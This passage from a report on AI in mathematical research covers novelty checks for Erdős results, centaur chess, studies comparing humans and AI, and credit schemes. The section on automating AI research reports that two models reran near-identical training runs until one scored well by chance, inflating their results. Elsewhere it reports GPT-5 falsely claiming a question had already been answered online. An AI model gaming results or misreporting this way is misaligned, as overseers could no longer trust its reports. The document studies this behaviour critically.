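Feng and colleagues say that, in their experience, human mathematicians very rarely announce results that turn out redundant in this way. They suggest that the AI solutions are often so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a human had found them. A mathematician who noticed the answer to a minor Erdős problem might have put it in a remark, or never published it.

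Some of these answers are almost impossible to look up. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper settles Problem 1089, and its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to the conjecture in Problem 707 decades before Erdős posed it. Even Problem 281, which Tao called "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, turned out to have an earlier solution in the literature. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Tao judged the AI's proof to be "rather different" from earlier ones.

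There is also a selection effect, because problems that already have a solution somewhere tend to be easier. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 problems marked open have already been solved, and that an AI can solve 10% of those but only 1% of the other 900. It will solve ten problems that were already solved and nine that were unsolved. More than half of its successes will be rediscoveries, even though only a tenth of the list was out of date.

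The figures in this example are invented, but DeepMind's results look similar. Aletheia worked out its own answers to eight problems, in whole or in part, and people later found earlier solutions to four of them. Feng and colleagues think it is plausible that someone also solved the remaining four problems years ago but never published the solutions.

This effect should weaken as models solve harder problems. People who solve a hard problem usually publicize the solution, so it is less likely to be forgotten.

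### Proofs reproduced from training data

If a solution is old, it may also be unclear whether the model worked it out or remembered it. Training adjusts a model's parameters so that it predicts text better. The model can absorb the steps of a proof this way without reliably learning who wrote them. When it later produces those steps, its output may not identify the paper they came from, and the user may not either.

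Bubeck and colleagues include a good example, which they call a cautionary tale. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 a question about codes that had interested them for years. Suppose there are n points and several lists of pairs of those points. How few lists are enough to ensure that, for every group of two or more points, at least one list contains an odd number of the pairs within that group?

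GPT-5 at first kept giving Guruswami and Gopalan an answer of about n, with a series of faulty arguments. Its output even included the false claim that one of them had already asked the question on a website and received this answer. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant proof that at least n/2 lists, rounded down, are necessary. The two then found a way to use exactly that many, without using AI, and were excited to have a complete solution.

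They soon learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5's half of the proof was exactly the same as his. When somebody later asked GPT-5 Pro about the question in a new conversation, it named Alon's paper.

This looks very much like reproduction from training, but an identical proof isn't enough to establish that. After Feng and colleagues published their results, Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that Aletheia's construction for Problem 935 was the same as one he had posted under a different problem on 20 November 2025. The team checked the logs and found that Aletheia had not opened that page, and the comment was too recent to be in the model's training data. Aletheia must have reached the construction some other way, perhaps because it is a natural one for experts and models alike.

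By contrast, Feng and colleagues consider Aletheia's answer to Problem 1089 a very likely case of "subconscious" plagiarism. Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper that contains the answer, but in its reasoning it repeatedly mentioned a sequel with a very similar title and authors.

Logs can show that a model looked something up, but they can't rule out that it learned the proof in training. Dates are better evidence, because a model can't have learned from something that appeared after its training data ended. Dates don't help with most Erdős problems, though, because the earlier solutions are decades old.

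### How to check whether a result is new

The cases above suggest a procedure, most of which takes little effort. It is best to do the first three steps before asking a model to solve the problem.

1. **Trace the statement to its source.** Find every paper in which the author posed the problem, and look for near-duplicates. Problem 935 overlapped with Problem 367 on the same website.
2. **Ask several models to find a solution rather than produce one.** Use a fresh conversation for each, and tell the model to search even if a website says the problem is open. Describe the problem in more than one vocabulary, and ask for more general theorems that would imply the answer.
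3. **Search beyond research papers.** Earlier answers have turned up in blog posts, forum comments and olympiad tests, and in at least one paper in German.
4. **Search again with the proof in hand.** Once there is a proof, its main lemma or construction gives the searcher something more specific to look for. For Problem 397, this would be the identity between the two products.
5. **Ask the people whose methods the proof uses.** Pomerance could say within days how close the proof of 728 was to his own work.
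6. **Compare the proof with the nearest earlier one.** If they are nearly the same, check the model's logs and the date its training data ended.
7. **Publish the search, including what it failed to find.** A claim should give the date and say who searched, with which tools. "No earlier solution found" is a claim people can support, while "never solved before" usually isn't.

Bloom and Tao began posting reports of unsuccessful literature searches on the Erdős website after October 2025. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in the published literature. It is weak evidence when only a language model has searched, since a model can miss a result that exists only in an old printed book. The judgment of a specialist who has followed the problem for years is much better evidence.

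Waiting after a claim is published also helps. DeepMind held back its results for almost two months while it searched for earlier work, but van Doorn recognized his construction only after publication.

### What changed in 2026

The mistaken claims of 2025 mostly concerned problems that few people were following. By the spring of 2026, AI was solving problems that specialists had studied closely, so it was much less likely that an existing solution had been overlooked.

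Problem 1196 is about primitive sets, in which no number divides any other. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, and it found a solution. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had been thinking about the problem for seven years and had discussed it with several other experts. If a solution had already been published, one of them would almost certainly have known.

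The unit distance disproof of May 2026 was even less likely to repeat an earlier result, because mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture and a published counterexample would have been big news. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation".

In October 2025 Bloom objected that GPT-5 had solved none of the ten problems, but in 2026 he and Adamczewski credited GPT-6 Astra with two of the hard conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. AI had solved no Erdős problems of that caliber a year earlier, and Epoch AI gives Bloom's estimate that it had solved only three to five before these two.

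Disputes over newness now tend to concern ideas rather than theorems, as in the Navier–Stokes case. A literature search can't settle whether unpublished work influenced a proof. Epoch AI notes that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them.

It is still hard to tell whether a less famous problem has already been solved. Each of the 372 families of results that OpenAI released in October 2026 needs a search for earlier solutions, and some will probably turn out to have them.

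## Whether the human still adds anything: centaur chess and later comparisons

When a skilled person and an AI produce a result together, the person may have made it possible or only slowed the machine down. Finding out which requires comparing the team with the machine alone and the person alone, giving each the same time and budget. Announcements usually describe only the team. For example, nobody has reported how Claude does on the Riemann hypothesis with the same computing power but without Alpöge's guidance.

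Chess players have come closest to making this comparison, and they have done so for long enough that the answer has changed. They call a human and a machine playing as one side a centaur.

### Deep Blue's human team

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match in New York. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 a year earlier. Deep Blue chose its own moves during each game, but the rules allowed its engineers to change the program between games. Several grandmasters, including Joel Benjamin and Miguel Illescas, helped the engineers prepare.

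Some of this work targeted Kasparov specifically. Illescas said in a 2009 interview that on the morning of the last game the team had programmed Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight if Kasparov played a particular pawn move in the Caro-Kann Defence. Kasparov played it that day, Deep Blue sacrificed the knight, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had caused a strange rook move at the end of the first game, and that the engineers then fixed it.

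Kasparov's main complaint was about the second game. Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and played a quiet move that left him without counterplay. He thought no computer of the time would do that. He hinted that a grandmaster had intervened, comparing the episode to Diego Maradona's "hand of God" goal, and asked for records of the computer's calculations. He also objected that IBM's team had been able to study his games for years, while he had seen almost none of Deep Blue's.

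IBM replied that people had worked on the program only between games, as the rules allowed, and that nobody had interfered during play. It later published the logs, but it refused a rematch and retired the machine. No good evidence of interference has come out since.

Even by IBM's account, Kasparov lost the match to a computer whose staff could adapt it to him overnight. He had human helpers too. It is fair to say that a computer beat the world champion in individual games, but the match result is a little weaker as evidence about the machine, because nobody knows how an unaltered Deep Blue would have done over all six games.

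### Advanced Chess and two amateurs

Kasparov responded by trying to play alongside a computer. In June 1998 he met Veselin Topalov, a leading grandmaster, in León, Spain, in a format he called Advanced Chess. Each player could consult a PC with a chess program and a database of earlier games. The match ended 3–3. A month before, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, and he concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

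That is a plausible reading of ten games, but both grandmasters in León played with a program, so the match could not show whether either one played better than his program would have alone.

The 2005 freestyle tournament on the Playchess website was a better test because people, computers and teams of both could enter, so centaurs competed directly against machines. One machine was Hydra, a specially built chess computer that beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½ that June. Hydra did not win the tournament, and Kasparov wrote in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* that it was no match for a strong human player with a relatively weak laptop. If he was right, a good centaur in 2005 was better than a machine that was itself far better than a top grandmaster.

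The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs who ran several chess programs on three ordinary computers. They were rated about 1,700 and 1,400, roughly club level, and they beat teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov thought they won because they were good at directing the programs, making them search deeply in the positions that mattered and comparing the programs' answers. He concluded that weak players with a good process could beat both a strong computer and strong players with a worse process.

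People have quoted this conclusion ever since, often about jobs unrelated to chess, but it rests on one tournament. Nobody had the amateurs and grandmasters swap methods, or ran the three computers with a simple program that picked the majority move. The second test would have been especially useful, because a scaffold now does some of what Cramton and Stephen did.

### How the advantage disappeared

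Centaurs seem to have kept an edge for some years. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that centaurs won 53 games at the 2014 Freestyle Battle and engines (chess programs playing alone) won 42. He called the centaur team Intagrand the best chess player alive. The totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many games each kind of entrant played, since a larger group can win more games without being better.

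In the same year Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top grandmasters, played four games against the engine Stockfish. In two of them he could consult an older engine, Rybka, and he drew one of those and lost the other. Rybka was running on a 2008 laptop and Stockfish on a much faster computer, so Nakamura may well have improved on Rybka's play and still lost. Testing whether the human adds anything requires giving both sides the same computing power.

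In 2017 the engine Zor, playing without human help, won a freestyle tournament called the Ultimate Challenge, ahead of the centaurs. This is the most direct evidence that the centaurs' advantage had gone, but it is again a single event, and the entrants' computers may not have been equally powerful.

The gap between people and engines makes the result easy to believe. Chess ratings predict that a player who is rated D points below an opponent will score, on average,

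1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game. The leading engines now have ratings at least 700 points above the best human's. With D = 700 the formula gives about 0.017, or one draw in every 29 games and no wins. (Engines earn their ratings mostly against each other, so the figure is rough.) A person that far behind will seldom be right when disagreeing with the engine. Still, this only shows that people are much worse alone. A weaker partner can add something if they know when to speak up, as the amateurs of 2005 did.

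Correspondence chess provides more games. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines, so its top events are contests between centaurs. Decisive games were common before engines became strong. In recent world championship finals, roughly nine games in ten have been draws.

If human judgment still added much, players with better judgment should regularly beat the others, and they don't. But frequent draws don't prove that it adds nothing. Suppose good judgment lets a player win 3% of games, lose 1% and draw the rest. The player's average score would be 51%, and it would take about 400 games to distinguish that from luck with reasonable confidence. In a final with 17 players, each plays only 16. Every player in these finals also has a human involved, so here too there is no comparison with an engine alone.

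The 2017 tournament and the draw rates support the conclusion that the human contribution at the top of chess became too small to detect about ten to twenty years after Deep Blue. Champions describe choosing openings and long-term plans that their engines undervalued, and some are probably right about particular games, but these accounts are anecdotes, as are the León match and the lesson about process.

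### The 106 experiments

The largest comparison outside chess is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together, so it can show whether the human adds anything to the AI.

The analysis expresses each difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. The combinations did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Both results can hold because a poor reader of X-rays, say, will improve with advice from a good program, but the hospital would have done better to use the program's answers directly.

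Vaccaro and colleagues call the first comparison augmentation and the second synergy. Many studies of AI tools measure only augmentation, which is little help in judging a milestone claim because it can be large even when the person makes the machine's answers worse.

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same program accuracy, the same interface and people from the same pool on different tasks:

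| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The wider data follow this pattern. Combining people with AI improved performance where the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and reduced it where the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so a person who was bad at the task could overrule a good answer.

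The type of task also mattered. The combination did worse when people had to choose from fixed options (g = −0.27) and better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). However, the estimate for creative tasks rests on only 34 measurements and is statistically compatible with no gain. The evidence that the two kinds of task differ is stronger than the evidence for a gain on creative tasks.

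These results are now mostly of historical interest. The experiments are at least three years older than the models in the rest of this report, and about 85% of the measurements come from tasks with a fixed set of options. Using the better of two noisy scores as the baseline sets it slightly too high, which makes the combination look slightly worse than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that either a person or an AI can't do alone, which would exclude many of the proofs people now produce with AI.

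### Newer studies

Few later studies compare all three groups: humans alone, AI alone, and humans with AI. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, comes close. It had teams judge whether published results in quantitative social science could be reproduced. People with AI assistance did better than teams in which the AI led, but no better than people without AI, so the humans contributed more than the AI did in this task.

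*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) criticizes the experiments behind the 2024 meta-analysis for seldom helping people learn how to work with the system. Someone new to a program can't know where it tends to go wrong. Cramton and Stephen, by contrast, already knew their chess programs well when they entered the tournament. If the criticism is right, the average of −0.23 may describe beginners better than practised users.

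The evaluation organization METR ran a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which people had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the comparison varies only the model, it measures what the better model adds. Measuring what the people add would require comparing their results with those of the same model working alone.

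### One proof with and without experts

A group in Beijing did something like this in September 2026, partly by accident. The mathematicians Bin Guo and Song-Yan Xie wanted a new proof of the Miyaoka–Mori criterion, a decades-old theorem about when a geometric shape must contain rational curves, which are curves traced out by fractions of polynomials. They hoped to avoid the standard proof's detour through number systems in which some prime number equals zero.

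Liu says that they and a colleague first tried GPT-6 Astra Pro in its web interface and got no proof, even after many rounds of mathematical guidance. They then passed the problem to the developers of Pharos, a scaffold that runs several copies of GPT-6 Astra as a research group. One agent plans the work and records every approach, seven others attempt proofs, and a separate one checks their claims.

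| System | Expert help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro, web interface | Many rounds of guidance | No proof |
| Pharos with GPT-6 Astra | The problem only | Proof after 19 hours 57 minutes |
| Pharos with GPT-6 Astra | The problem and written suggestions | Essentially the same proof after 11 hours 38 minutes |

The first two rows don't compare work with and without a human on equal terms, because Pharos had seven workers, a checker and 20 hours, and its agents produced about 20 million tokens of output. The rows show that a scaffold with a lot of compute helped more than expert guidance in a chat window. Liu also chose the case, so results on other problems may have gone the other way.

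The last two rows are a much cleaner test, since only the suggestions changed. In an appendix to Guo and Xie (2026), *Constructing Rational Curves via Jets on Projective Varieties with Non-Nef Canonical Bundle*, the developers explain how the suggestions helped. The experts had listed the routes they had already ruled out and a few that looked promising. Pharos tried the promising ones and found counterexamples within an hour. None of those routes became part of the proof, but the way they failed showed what the remaining obstacle was, so Pharos started working on it much sooner. It also used about a third as much of its subscription allowance.

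The experts were not necessary here, but they seem to have saved more than eight hours. There was only one run of each kind, though, and two runs without any suggestions might also have differed by several hours. A fair comparison would also count the time the experts spent on their failed attempts, which was probably much more than eight hours.

The experts had meant Pharos to have their notes from the start, but somebody accidentally left the files out of the first run. About 19 hours in, Guo and Xie received a progress report, saw Pharos exploring routes they had ruled out, and suggested stopping it. The developers followed their own rule of continuing while Pharos still identified a promising direction, and the proof arrived an hour later. If the experts had made the final decision, as people did in nearly all of the 106 experiments, the team would have done worse than the machine alone.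 Their advice was reasonable given their mistaken belief that Pharos had their notes.

### AI research without the researchers

Proof is a favorable case for the machine. In AI research, the human contribution still looked large in October 2026, when *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarized a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. They had to match a method from a recent human paper that has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access.

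GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we ignore that it made training much slower. Even this improvement seems to have come from techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, despite reasoning that this would inflate the result. A person therefore had to check everything. A team would have done this checking as a matter of course, and here it was more valuable than a hint.

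Having the idea was only part of the difficulty. Newer models that had apparently memorized the paper did better but still did not match the original. Neither did Fable 5, which received the paper's full text in a separate experiment. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out an idea is still a bottleneck. The test did not include one experienced researcher working with Fable 5, so it does not show how far such a team would have got.

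The human side also has an advantage in the 15% figure, which compares an ordinary attempt by a machine with one of the better results people have published. Epoch AI chose a paper whose method worked. Most research projects don't produce anything as good, so a typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen well short.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies that avoid some of this by using questions from unpublished papers. Agents worked on each for six days with thousands of dollars of computing, and the papers' authors graded the output. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Including Epoch AI's, there are only three cases, but their results are consistent and differ from what one would expect from the mathematics of the same year.

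### Where the chess analogy holds

Like chess, a mathematical problem stated in Lean has fixed rules and a clear result, because a proof either passes or fails. The history of centaur chess is therefore a good guide to that part of research. A person who suggests an approach competes with a machine that can try that approach and dozens of others for a few hundred dollars. The Pharos runs look like chess somewhere between 2005 and 2017, when the person still helped but was no longer essential.

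One difference between chess and mathematics makes the analogy less gloomy for people. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so human partners had less and less to add as engines approached it. Mathematics has no such limit because there is always a harder problem, and human help that no longer matters on one problem may be decisive on the next.

The analogy fits research as a whole less well. Liu thinks it suits competitions, which have a fixed syllabus and problems known to have solutions. A research question may have no answer that anyone can reach, and it is often hard to tell if a partial result is progress. A chess program could play millions of games against itself and learn from who won, but a research system has no comparable way to learn whether a question was worth asking.

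Two of Liu's cases show people doing this other part of the work. In one, the scaffold Rethlas worked on the conjecture that certain polynomials attached to matroids, which are abstract models of dependence, have only real zeros. Rethlas found a counterexample in five hours and stopped. The human authors saw that its construction was more general and used it to show that the polynomials' coefficients need not even rise to a single peak and then fall, which refuted a second well-known conjecture.

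In the other, Henry Bosch suggested to Pharos that two problems he and Alec Shelley were studying, one about networks of shortest paths and one about colliding particles, might belong to a common framework. Within an hour of his suggestion, Pharos had written a definition that covered both.

Neither case shows that a machine couldn't have done the human part. Nobody asked Rethlas to generalize its counterexample or gave Pharos an open-ended instruction to look for connections between the two problems. Claude Fable 5.1 failed to find the framework alone, but it is a different model and had no such scaffold, so the failure could have several causes. A proper test would give people, machines and teams the same field and budget, let them choose their own questions, and have specialists judge the results without knowing who produced them. It would be slow, because the value of a question may take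 years to become clear.

Most milestone claims don't depend on that test. When AI is said to have proved a famous conjecture, people chose the question long ago, and chess suggests that the human partner's contribution to answering it can shrink quickly. A claim that AI can do research also covers choosing the question, and neither chess nor any of these comparisons has yet measured what people add to that choice.

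## How to record who did what

Few results come with a comparison run, so readers usually have to judge the human contribution from whatever record the people involved kept. Google DeepMind, the volunteers who track the Erdős problems, and a research group in Berlin have each proposed a way to categorize such records. Their schemes can classify the same result very differently.

### Three test cases

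Aletheia produced all the mathematics in the eigenweights paper, which grew out of joint work by the mathematicians Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang. The three had calculated some of the constants, called eigenweights, but had no general formula. Aletheia found one using techniques from algebraic combinatorics that were unfamiliar to them. According to Feng and colleagues, people only posed the question and wrote the text.

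The independence polynomials paper is about sets of points in a network where no two points are linked. Physicists use these sets to model gas molecules that repel each other. Lee and Seo wanted lower bounds on a weighted count of the sets. A Gemini model proved the first inequality they needed. Aletheia supplied a strategy, including several key lemmas, for a harder version with two kinds of molecule, and Lee and Seo turned it into a proof. In places they kept only Aletheia's statement and found their own argument for it. People who work with AI more often make the plan themselves and leave the details to the model.

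In the Riemann proof, Alpöge chose the ideas and the setting, and Claude supplied many of the steps.

### DeepMind's two axes

Feng and colleagues published their scheme in February 2026, after mathematicians they consulted had asked for more openness about both AI's role and the importance of the results. They grade the two separately. The grades for autonomy are:

| Grade | Who produced the mathematics |
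|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People produced the core. Any AI help was minor, such as a literature search or a routine proof the author could have written. |
| C, human-AI collaboration | People and AI both contributed in an essential way. |
| A, essentially autonomous | AI produced the core without any essential human intervention. |

The levels of significance apply to any result, whoever produced it:

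| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or a PhD student's exercise |
| 1, minor novelty | New, but not enough for a research paper |
| 2, publication grade | Publishable in a research journal in good standing |
| 3, major advance | Publishable in one of the top five general mathematics journals |
| 4, landmark breakthrough | Of generational importance, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

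DeepMind's team graded the eigenweights paper A2 and the independence polynomials paper C2. By the same definitions, the Riemann proof would be C4.

Two axes make it harder to pass off an easy result as a great one just because a machine found it alone. The team graded its autonomous solution to Erdős Problem #1051 only A1, and the others A0. Level 2 is much less informative because it covers most of what professional mathematicians publish. Feng and colleagues warn that an A2 paper doesn't mean AI has reached the level of human mathematicians.

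The Aletheia team modeled the scheme on the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars, which run from 0 to 5 according to how much of the driving the car does and whether a person must be ready to take over. The comparison can mislead because a car's level describes what it should do on every trip under stated conditions, while an A grade describes one finished result. Aletheia earned an A for the eigenweights result but failed on most of the research problems the team gave it.

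### What counts as essential

The grades depend heavily on the word "essential", and the definitions treat people and machines differently. AI's contribution can count as minor if the human author could have supplied it, but there is no equivalent rule for human contributions that the AI could have supplied. With such a rule, the independence polynomials paper might move from C towards A, since a model might have produced the detailed proofs.

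Even the existing rule is hard to apply. DeepMind's team gave an H to a paper on algorithms for making decisions under uncertainty, partly because its authors could have done the AI's part themselves. But the AI, Aletheia, found a significantly better bound than the mathematicians had. The grade is still defensible, because a weaker human bound was enough for the paper's main purpose and the AI did a small share of the work.

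Feng and colleagues also give an H when AI leads a person to a key idea but makes no mathematical contribution of its own, even if the research would not have happened without the AI. Parts of the independence polynomials paper are close to this case, but Aletheia's lemmas and its idea of using "dual sets" were definite mathematical contributions, so C seems right for the paper as a whole.

### Interaction cards

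DeepMind's team also published a "Human-AI Interaction Card" for some of its papers. The name comes from model cards, the short documents developers use to describe their models. An interaction card lists what people asked, what each system answered and what people did next, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs.

The eigenweights card has three exchanges. People first asked Aletheia for the eigenweights of one standard family of groups, Type A, and it solved the problem. They then asked about Type C and Type D, and it adapted the same tools each time. As summarized on the card, the later requests contained little more than the name of the next family, which supports the A grade. The card leaves out the earlier benchmark problem that led the researchers to think the general question might be within reach.

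A card can also make an exchange look tidier than it was. One card condenses the work on a generalization of Problem #1051 into five entries, though Feng and colleagues say elsewhere that this interaction was too messy to replicate exactly. The card on independence polynomials credits Gemini 3 Deep Think with the first inequality, while the main text credits Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Readers need the raw logs to resolve such questions.

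The record should name the scaffold as well as the model. Gemini Deep Think failed on all three eigenweights prompts when the team tried them on it, although it used the same base model as Aletheia and a similar amount of computing.

For results graded C or A, Feng and colleagues suggest that authors publish at least the prompts and outputs containing the essential new insights. This is a weak standard because authors choose which exchanges to show and can leave out the failures. Jiang and colleagues recommend also keeping the unsuccessful branches where lawful and practical.

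### The Erdős wiki

Terence Tao started a community wiki to track AI's contributions to the Erdős problems. Its contributors sorted the main results by whether human involvement was "significant" and whether comparable earlier work existed. They listed supporting work, such as formalization, separately.

The wiki is no longer updated, and its latest data are from 30 June 2026. (Quanta Magazine reported in August that Tao had stepped away from the Erdős community to focus on getting work done.) Jiang and colleagues counted the entries:

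| Category | Human involvement | Comparable earlier work | Problems | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | Not significant | None identified | 57 | 61 |
| AI alongside literature | Not significant | Found afterwards | 24 | 25 |
| AI building on literature | Not significant | Known beforehand | 37 | 38 |
| Human-AI collaboration | Significant | Varies | 116 | 132 |
| Literature search | – | – | 77 | 84 |
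| Formalization | – | – | 184 | 185 |
| Rewriting | – | – | 9 | 10 |
| Computation | – | – | 3 | 3 |

Jiang and colleagues warn that the wiki includes partial, incorrect and unverified results along with full solutions, so it doesn't show that AI solved 57 Erdős problems alone. A problem can also appear in several categories, so adding up the category counts would include some problems more than once. Contributors chose what to include, and the wiki doesn't give the number of problems people tried.

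Entries can also move when somebody finds an older paper. The first two rows contain 86 records in which people did little and knew of no comparable work at the start. Such work later turned up for 25 of them (29%) and may turn up for others.

The wiki covers only Erdős problems, but its rules are easy to apply to other results. The independence polynomials paper and the Riemann proof would both count as human-AI collaborations. The eigenweights result would probably be "AI standalone", though someone who considered Feng, Yun and Zhang's earlier examples comparable could call it "AI building on literature".

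### Levels of delegation

*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Zuse Institute Berlin, describes five levels of AI use according to how much work the researcher hands over. Its purpose is to help researchers choose a way of working rather than to assign credit.

| Level | What the AI does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Classical | Nothing | Everything |
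| 1, Consultant | Answers specific questions | Asks and evaluates |
| 2, Typist | Writes text or code but doesn't run it | Thinks, reviews and decides |
| 3, Collaborator | Carries out a task, testing and revising its work | Reviews each output and assigns the next task |
| 4, Research associate | Works through a research plan for hours or days | Steers and audits |

The eigenweights project fits Level 3 best, because people gave Aletheia a task, looked at the answer and assigned the next one. Lee and Seo's request for help with the harder problem looks more like Level 1, because they asked a model a question, judged the answer and did the rest of the work themselves.

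Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis is closest to Level 4. He brought ideas and a promising direction, and he guided Claude while it did much of the work. His remark that Claude far outpaced him near the end suggests he delegated more as the project went on. He used Lean to check the proof instead of auditing it the way the guide recommends.

### Where the schemes disagree

| Result | DeepMind's grade | Wiki category | Delegation level |
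|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenweights | A2 | AI standalone | 3 |
| Independence polynomials | C2 | Human-AI collaboration | 1 |
| Riemann proof | C4 | Human-AI collaboration | 4 |

Only the grades A2 and C2 come from DeepMind. The other entries apply the published definitions, and some are debatable.

The two schemes differ most on the eigenweights paper and the Riemann proof. DeepMind's scheme ranks the eigenweights paper as more autonomous, because nobody gave Aletheia an idea. The delegation scheme ranks the Riemann proof higher, because Alpöge handed over a much larger and longer job. Both rankings are reasonable, since a person can delegate months of work and still supply the idea that makes it succeed.

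The delegation scheme does not fit the work on independence polynomials well. Zimmer and colleagues say that at Level 1 the researcher still does the core intellectual work, but Aletheia supplied much of the strategy in response to a single prompt. The amount of work the AI did does not show how important its ideas were.

The highest categories don't mean the same thing either. Zimmer and colleagues expect regular human review and course correction even at Level 4, while a result that required essential human intervention would not qualify for DeepMind's A. If a company describes a result as "the highest level of autonomy", readers should check which classification it is using.

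### What a single label leaves out

All three schemes give a result a short label that doesn't show which stages people handled. The wiki puts the independence polynomials and the Riemann proof in the same category, though people wrote the detailed proof in one case and chose the central ideas in the other. Jiang and colleagues instead recommend recording human help as a history of interventions.

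One paragraph can be enough to record who did what. *On Erdős Problem 767* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5 Pro could not provide useful mathematical help at first. The authors proved several small cases and a related theorem themselves, then gave the AI both manuscripts and asked it to propose a general conjecture. Its first proposal was wrong, but its second, after further exchanges, became the paper's main theorem. The AI also did some calculations and edited the language, and the authors wrote and checked the final version. Calling this "human-AI collaboration" would be accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the AI had found the proof rather than proposed the statement.

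The people who assign the labels often have a stake in which label is chosen. AI companies benefit when their systems look capable. Feng and colleagues describe a "somewhat perverse incentive" for mathematicians to also overstate AI's part, because it brings their work far more attention. Authors who care more about personal credit have a reason to understate AI's part.

DeepMind's grades show the difficulty of judging one's own work. Tony Feng helped raise the eigenweights question, wrote the paper about the answer, and co-led the project that graded it. Lee also co-wrote the grading paper. The grades look fair, and outsiders can use the published prompts to challenge them, but grades from an independent panel would be more convincing.

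### Authorship and credit

The list of authors is an even worse guide to who did the mathematics. Feng is the sole author of the eigenweights paper, though Aletheia produced its mathematics. OpenAI named only itself as author of the unit distance disproof. Wouter van Doorn told Quanta Magazine that many of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI".

Feng and his co-authors left Aletheia off the author list because they hold that authors must be accountable for everything in a paper, including whether it credits earlier work properly, and that only people can bear this responsibility. The author list therefore shows who is accountable for the paper, and authors have to describe who contributed what somewhere else.

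The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 takes a similar position. According to The Next Web, it recommends that mathematicians disclose all use of AI tools, take personal responsibility for their results and not list AI systems as authors. Listing a company as the author doesn't go against the last recommendation, but it doesn't identify a person who takes responsibility for the results.

The European Mathematical Society has been more cautious. In an August statement, also titled *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, its executive committee said that mathematicians held a wide range of views on the Declaration and that its own discussions had also been divided.

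The European Mathematical Society returned to the subject two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the announcement a milestone in the history of mathematics. It points out that OpenAI is the paper's author, although the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. It says Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested a closely related strategy, and mentions recent progress by Alpöge and Buckmaster.

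The society says that questions of authorship and credit "will need to be resolved", but it doesn't propose a rule. It says more firmly that OpenAI's use of an internal model unavailable to other mathematicians is a major problem. This also matters for the record, because outsiders can't rerun such a model to check an account of how much help it needed.

### A disclosure form

Jiang and colleagues offer a checklist for reporting AI-assisted mathematics. It covers the exact target, the checking, the system and its resources, the number of attempts, the published files, the human contribution, and originality and review. They want authors to complete every field or mark it "not applicable", so that nobody takes a blank field to mean there was no human help.

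The form below arranges similar questions by stage and answers them for the Riemann proof. The checking is the best-documented part. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, volunteers ran the checking programs on an exported copy of the proof, which kept any malicious code in the original files from affecting the programs. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that an independent rebuild reproduced the exported proof byte for byte.

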